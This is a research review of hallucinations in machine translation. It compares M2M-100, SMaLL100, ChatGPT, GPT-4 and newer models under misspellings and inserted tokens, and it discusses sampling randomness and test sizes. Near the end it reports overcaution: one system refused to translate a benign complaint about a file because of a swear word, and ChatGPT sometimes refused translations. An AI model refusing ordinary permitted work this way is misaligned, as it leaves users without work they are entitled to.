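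Three of the models belong to the M2M-100 family of encoder–decoder Transformers, which translate directly between 100 languages. They have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 7.5 billion sentence pairs. A fourth model, SMaLL100, has 330 million parameters. Its developers trained it to imitate the largest M2M-100 model, using 100,000 sentence pairs for each language pair so that the common languages would not dominate. The other two are the spring 2023 versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4.

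All the source sentences were English text from Wikipedia. Guerreiro and colleagues changed them in the same three ways as Xu and colleagues, with insertions at the beginning, misspellings and capital letters. For the misspellings, each character had a 1% chance of changing, so a sentence of 130 characters would get 1.3 errors on average, and about 27% of such sentences would get none. The published version adds a fourth, more realistic change, in which the researchers ran recordings of the sentences through a speech recogniser, discarded the worst 3% of the transcripts and translated the rest.

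The table gives the average hallucination rates from the preprint, which doesn't include GPT-4 or the speech transcripts. Each rate is the share of perturbed translations that were hallucinations, counting only sentences that all the models had translated well. The brackets show how many languages had at least one hallucination.

| Model | 7 low-resource languages | 19 medium-resource languages | 5 high-resource languages |
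|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% (2) | 0.009% (2) | 0.017% (1) |
| M2M, 418 million | 0.261% (5) | 0.140% (11) | 0% (0) |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% (3) | 0.035% (6) | 0% (0) |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% (4) | 0.017% (3) | 0% (0) |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% (4) | 0.183% (10) | 0% (0) |

A low-resource language is one with little training data, such as Welsh or Swahili. The high-resource languages were German, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Russian.

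These percentages represent very few hallucinations. Each model produced about 37,000 perturbed translations, or about 1,200 per language, so the rates imply roughly 54 hallucinations for the smallest M2M model, 15 for the middle one, 29 for the largest, 21 for SMaLL100 and 47 for ChatGPT. The hallucinations were also unevenly spread across languages. For example, SMaLL100's roughly 18 in low-resource languages came from just two languages. A different choice of languages could easily change the ranking of the models.

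The near-absence of failures in high-resource languages is a firmer result. Four of the five models had no failures in about 6,000 attempts each. If the attempts were independent, these four models are unlikely to have failure rates much above 0.05% on similar sentences with similar changes.

More training data and a larger model don't always reduce hallucinations. In Asturian, a Romance language of northern Spain, the largest M2M model hallucinated considerably more often than the smallest, although both had trained on the same data. The largest model still translated unaltered text into Asturian better, scoring 30.7 spBLEU to the smallest model's 24.8. This fits the near-zero correlation between the quality of the original translation and the risk of hallucination, though that correlation would be weak evidence on its own.

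### Rare under perturbation, common in some languages

These models can hallucinate often despite their low rates in the table. On unaltered text in low-resource directions, Guerreiro and colleagues found average hallucination rates of more than 10% for all three M2M models. Those rates cover a somewhat different set of languages, include translation into English, and come from different detection methods, but the gap is probably mainly due to the perturbation test keeping only the best-translated fifth of sentences. For a language that the model often translates badly, the test measures the effect of a typing error only on the few sentences that the model translated well without the error.

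SMaLL100 hallucinated on 2.4% of the unaltered sentences in low-resource directions, compared with 11.2% for the much larger model it learned from. Its decoder has 3 layers, compared with 12 in the M2M models, and the source contributed more to its output, as measured with ALTI+. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a weaker decoder has to rely more on what the encoder provides. This fits the idea that hallucination requires a decoder that can produce fluent text with little help from the source. However, SMaLL100 also trained on a more balanced set of languages, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the training data from that of the smaller decoder.

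Some of the hallucinations on unaltered text clearly came from the training data. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained toxic language, and the same wording appeared in translations of several unrelated source sentences. The researchers searched the collections behind the training data and found human translations that matched these outputs exactly. A model that has lost the content of its source can therefore output a whole memorised sentence. SMaLL100 had picked up some of these hallucinations from its teacher model.

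Using another M2M model as a backup often didn't help, especially with detached hallucinations, probably because the models share training data. Models from outside the family improved the translations much more. The M2M models did not do consistently worse on medical text than on Wikipedia text, whereas Wang and Sennrich's small model had hallucinated on a third of sentences about unfamiliar subjects. Few subjects are likely to be completely unfamiliar to a model trained on 7.5 billion pairs.

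### How ChatGPT's failures differed

ChatGPT's hallucinations under perturbation often consisted of text in the wrong language, added material, or a refusal to translate. The M2M models and SMaLL100 frequently repeated the same characters over and over, which ChatGPT never did in this test.

In two of the examples that Guerreiro and colleagues print, ChatGPT corrected the misspellings in an English sentence instead of translating it. Asked to translate a sentence about sharks into Lithuanian, it wrote a Lithuanian version of the instruction to translate, followed by the English sentence with "humams" and "Mosb" spelled correctly. It did the same in Czech with a sentence about a diverted plane, where it corrected "eatly", "beind" and "landnng".

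In these two cases the model recovered every intended word and reproduced the whole source sentence. The output was useless only because it wasn't a translation. In the Republicans Abroad example, by contrast, the model wrote a proper Chinese sentence with none of the source's content.

GPT-4 produced fewer hallucinations in low-resource languages than the other models, and it hallucinated in fewer languages. It produced none on the WMT 2022 test sets, which appeared after its training data ended, while ChatGPT still refused to translate some sentences. The Wikipedia test is older, so the models could have seen it in training. Guerreiro and colleagues checked for this by giving the GPT models the openings of its translations. The models reproduced the rest for at most two sentences per language, or about one in 1,000.

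Almost all of the language models' hallucinations disappeared when the researchers generated another translation of the same altered sentence. They attribute these hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation. The M2M models used beam search, which normally gives the same output for the same input, so any difference between their translations of the original and altered sentences must come from the alteration. ChatGPT and GPT-4 ran with their default settings, which choose each token partly at random. They can translate even an unaltered sentence in two different ways, so a difference between their translations may not come from the alteration.

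Suppose a language model refuses to translate, or answers in the wrong language, with probability $q$ on every attempt, whether or not the sentence contains an error. It will usually pass the first step of the test, because $q$ is small. It then fails the second step with probability $q$, and the test counts a hallucination under perturbation:

$$\text{measured rate}\approx q$$

ChatGPT's overall rate was about 0.13%, so random failures with $q=0.13\%$ could produce the entire result even if the perturbations had no effect. Translating each unaltered sentence several times as well would test whether the perturbations make failures more frequent, but the published study reports no such comparison.

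So ChatGPT's rate may not measure fragility at all. In many of the outputs it counts, ChatGPT failed to carry out the task. These outputs meet the definition of a perturbation-induced hallucination because they share almost no words with the original translation, but only a few of the printed examples, such as the Croatian sentence about the Spartacist Alliance, resemble the failure that Agarwal and colleagues described.

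### Failing to start the translation

An encoder–decoder translation model only translates, but a language model has to work out from its prompt that it should translate, and this step can go wrong. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* by putting errors in the instruction and leaving the source sentence intact. They used prompts such as "Tranzlate dhiss from", followed by the correct names of the two languages. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 text segments for each of three language pairs.

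Spelling errors in the prompt lowered the automatic scores, but the translations themselves usually changed little. Most of the drop came from extra text, such as a repetition of the source or a sentence introducing the translation. The models also answered in the wrong language more often when the prompt contained many errors. GPT-4o-mini's lower scores were more often due to worse translations than those of the other models. In general, the choice of prompt affected quality more than most realistic errors did.

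The models often produced a valid translation even when the instruction contained so many random letters that it began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Sometimes they first tried to decode the instruction as a cipher. The names of the languages and the source sentence were apparently enough to identify the task.

These errors would rarely count as hallucinations under the usual test. If a correct translation of 20 words comes with 60 words of explanation, a quarter of the output still matches the original translation. Only an answer in the wrong language or with no translation would bring the overlap close to zero.

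In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a language model that starts translation. They applied sparse autoencoders, which Suresh and colleagues had used to count active concepts, to the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They first collected about 1,000 internal features that were active in at least 60% of translation prompts, then kept the 45 that pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction.

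Switching off such features in one late layer raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points. Strengthening a single feature lowered the rate from 19.2% to 10.4% for English–Chinese translation. It also helped with Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although the researchers had found the feature using only Chinese. With the feature strengthened, the model more often wrote words that introduce a translation, which suggests that the feature helps it begin the right task.

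The 19.2% is not comparable with the fractions of a percent in the perturbation study, because Wu and colleagues count any unfaithful translation as a hallucination, including empty outputs, refusals and text in the wrong language. They also tested a small model on unaltered sentences that it did not necessarily translate well. Still, their study suggests how a stray word could cause the kind of failure seen in ChatGPT. If the word weakened these features, the model might comment on the sentence or copy it instead of translating it. Measuring the features before and after inserting a token would test this.

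Refusals can also have a simpler cause, the content of the source text. Vasileva and Sim examined translations by systems from the 2024 WMT competition, choosing segments with very low or perfect scores from human judges. They labelled 54 of 4,901 segments as containing text that was not in the source, mostly refusals or explanations. The stated reasons for refusing included vulgar language, threats and copyright. One model refused to translate a complaint about a file that wouldn't open, because the complaint contained a swear word.

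An inserted swear word could therefore make a language model replace a good translation with an apology. The overlap test would count the apology as a hallucination, even though it was a response to the swear word. Older kinds of failure still occur, too. Vasileva and Sim also give an example in which the output repeats the Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") dozens of times.

### Newer models lose less quality from misspellings

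The evidence on misspellings is more extensive, but it mostly concerns average quality. Peters and Martins compared four kinds of model by adding one error to between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set. They summarised the results in a number called the COMET-slope. If $p$ is the share of words with an error, the slope $\beta$ is the value that best fits

$$\text{COMET}(p)-\text{COMET}(0)\approx\beta p$$

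on a scale where COMET runs from 0 to 100. A slope of −20 means that the model would lose about 20 points if every word contained an error. When scoring, they gave COMET the correct source sentence, so the metric itself did not have to cope with misspellings.

The table shows their results for English–German translation. OPUS is a small model that translates only this language pair. NLLB is an encoder–decoder model for 202 languages, and Tower is a language model tuned for translation.

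| Model | Parameters | Score on clean text | Slope, swapped letters | Slope, missing letters | Slope, doubled letters | Slope, neighbouring keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 74 million | 84.6 | −73.6 | −69.4 | −56.4 | −74.1 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 87.8 | −22.5 | −22.1 | −3.7 | −26.2 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.2 | −19.4 | −18.4 | −3.2 | −28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 88.5 | −3.9 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −8.2 |

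The four models scored within 4 points of each other on clean text, but the best and worst would be about 70 points apart if every word had swapped letters. Ordinary writing has far fewer errors. Based on the fitted lines, OPUS would lose 3.7 points and GPT-3.5 would lose 0.2 if one word in 20 contained a swap, though the experiment didn't test such low error rates.

Neither size nor the number of languages covered is enough to explain the newer models' robustness. Peters and Martins repeated the English–French test with two multilingual models, M2M with 1.2 billion parameters and NLLB with 1.3 billion. NLLB held up about as well as its larger version, while M2M lost nearly as much quality as OPUS. Even an NLLB model with 600 million parameters did better than M2M. Something else about how NLLB was built or trained must matter, but Peters and Martins leave open what it is.

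The 1.2-billion M2M model also appears in the perturbation study, where it produced no hallucinations in French. So a model can lose much of its quality from misspellings without being prone to hallucinate after a small change. Although the perturbation study added only one or two errors per sentence and the slope test went up to an error in every word, the comparison shows why a steep slope can't replace a hallucination count.

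A shallow slope doesn't rule out hallucinations either, because rare complete failures hardly change an average. Another warning sign is that, in French–English translation, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept writing fluent English as Peters and Martins swapped more letters. NLLB's slope there was about −21, so its translations became less accurate.

Another of their experiments used social media posts, mostly from Twitter, that people had corrected by hand. They translated both versions of each post and measured the overlap between the two translations, as in the last step of the perturbation test. For English–German, the BLEU overlap was 82.1 out of 100 for OPUS and 87.1 for GPT-3.5. The errors lowered translation quality by an estimated 6.5 points for OPUS and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. The paper reports only averages, not the number of posts whose two translations had almost no overlap, which would have given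 a hallucination rate for naturally occurring errors.

Correcting the source before translating it helps the weaker models most. When at least half of the words had errors, a large neural spelling corrector raised OPUS's English–French score by more than 40 points but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On Reddit posts, correction made every model's translations worse on average. The corrector is also a neural text generator and can hallucinate, so it may remove one source of unrelated text but add another.

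### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

The models Peters and Martins tested date from 2024 or earlier. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones: 18 versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their program imitates real typing errors. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard for each language, swaps letters only if a typist would type them with different hands, and alters long words more often. It does not change numbers.

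Translation quality fell steadily as the number of errors rose. The average translation score for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters was 35.4 when 10% of words had errors, 31.4 at 40%, and 29.7 at 70%. Errors that ignored the keyboard layout lowered the score further, to 24.2 at 70%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen many realistic typing errors in their training data. If so, tests with random letters exaggerate the danger to ordinary users.

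Across all the tasks in the study, which also included mathematics and reading comprehension, the largest Gemma models lost 3.7% of their score at the lowest error rate and the smallest lost 9.9%. Model size made no consistent difference for Qwen3. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but did not make them more robust.

Typing errors harmed Gemma's translations from English less than its translations into English, probably because the models handle English best and can more easily correct errors in it. The 2023 perturbation study altered only English sentences, so its low hallucination rates may not hold when the typing error is in Bengali or Russian.

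Tests of individual languages are usually much smaller. *Lius* (2026) describes a model that translates Indonesian into Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. When the Indonesian word "kemudian" ("then") lost its first letter, the model still gave a suitable equivalent. The paper gives a few such examples, which show that the model can cope with an error but don't establish how often it fails.

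Nobody appears to have published results of the single-token test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The newest language models tested with a version of it seem to be GPT-4, LLaMA and Alpaca, all from 2023. Recent work on hallucinated translations gets its examples in other ways. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), for instance, trains a detector for Sinhala–English translation on outputs generated with high randomness and on translations with swapped names or distorted numbers.

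A new test could use the dataset described in *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025), which contains non-standard user texts and their normalised versions. Bawden and Sagot used it to examine the systems in that year's WMT competition. Translating both versions of each text and counting the pairs of translations with almost no overlap would give a hallucination rate for real errors. Inserting single tokens into the normalised versions would repeat the 2018 experiment.

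Such a test would have to be large. If a model produces no hallucinations in $n$ independent attempts, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,200 attempts, that is 0.25%, higher than most of the rates measured in 2023. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 translations without a failure, plus repeated translations of the unaltered sentences to separate the effect of the inserted token from the model's ordinary randomness.
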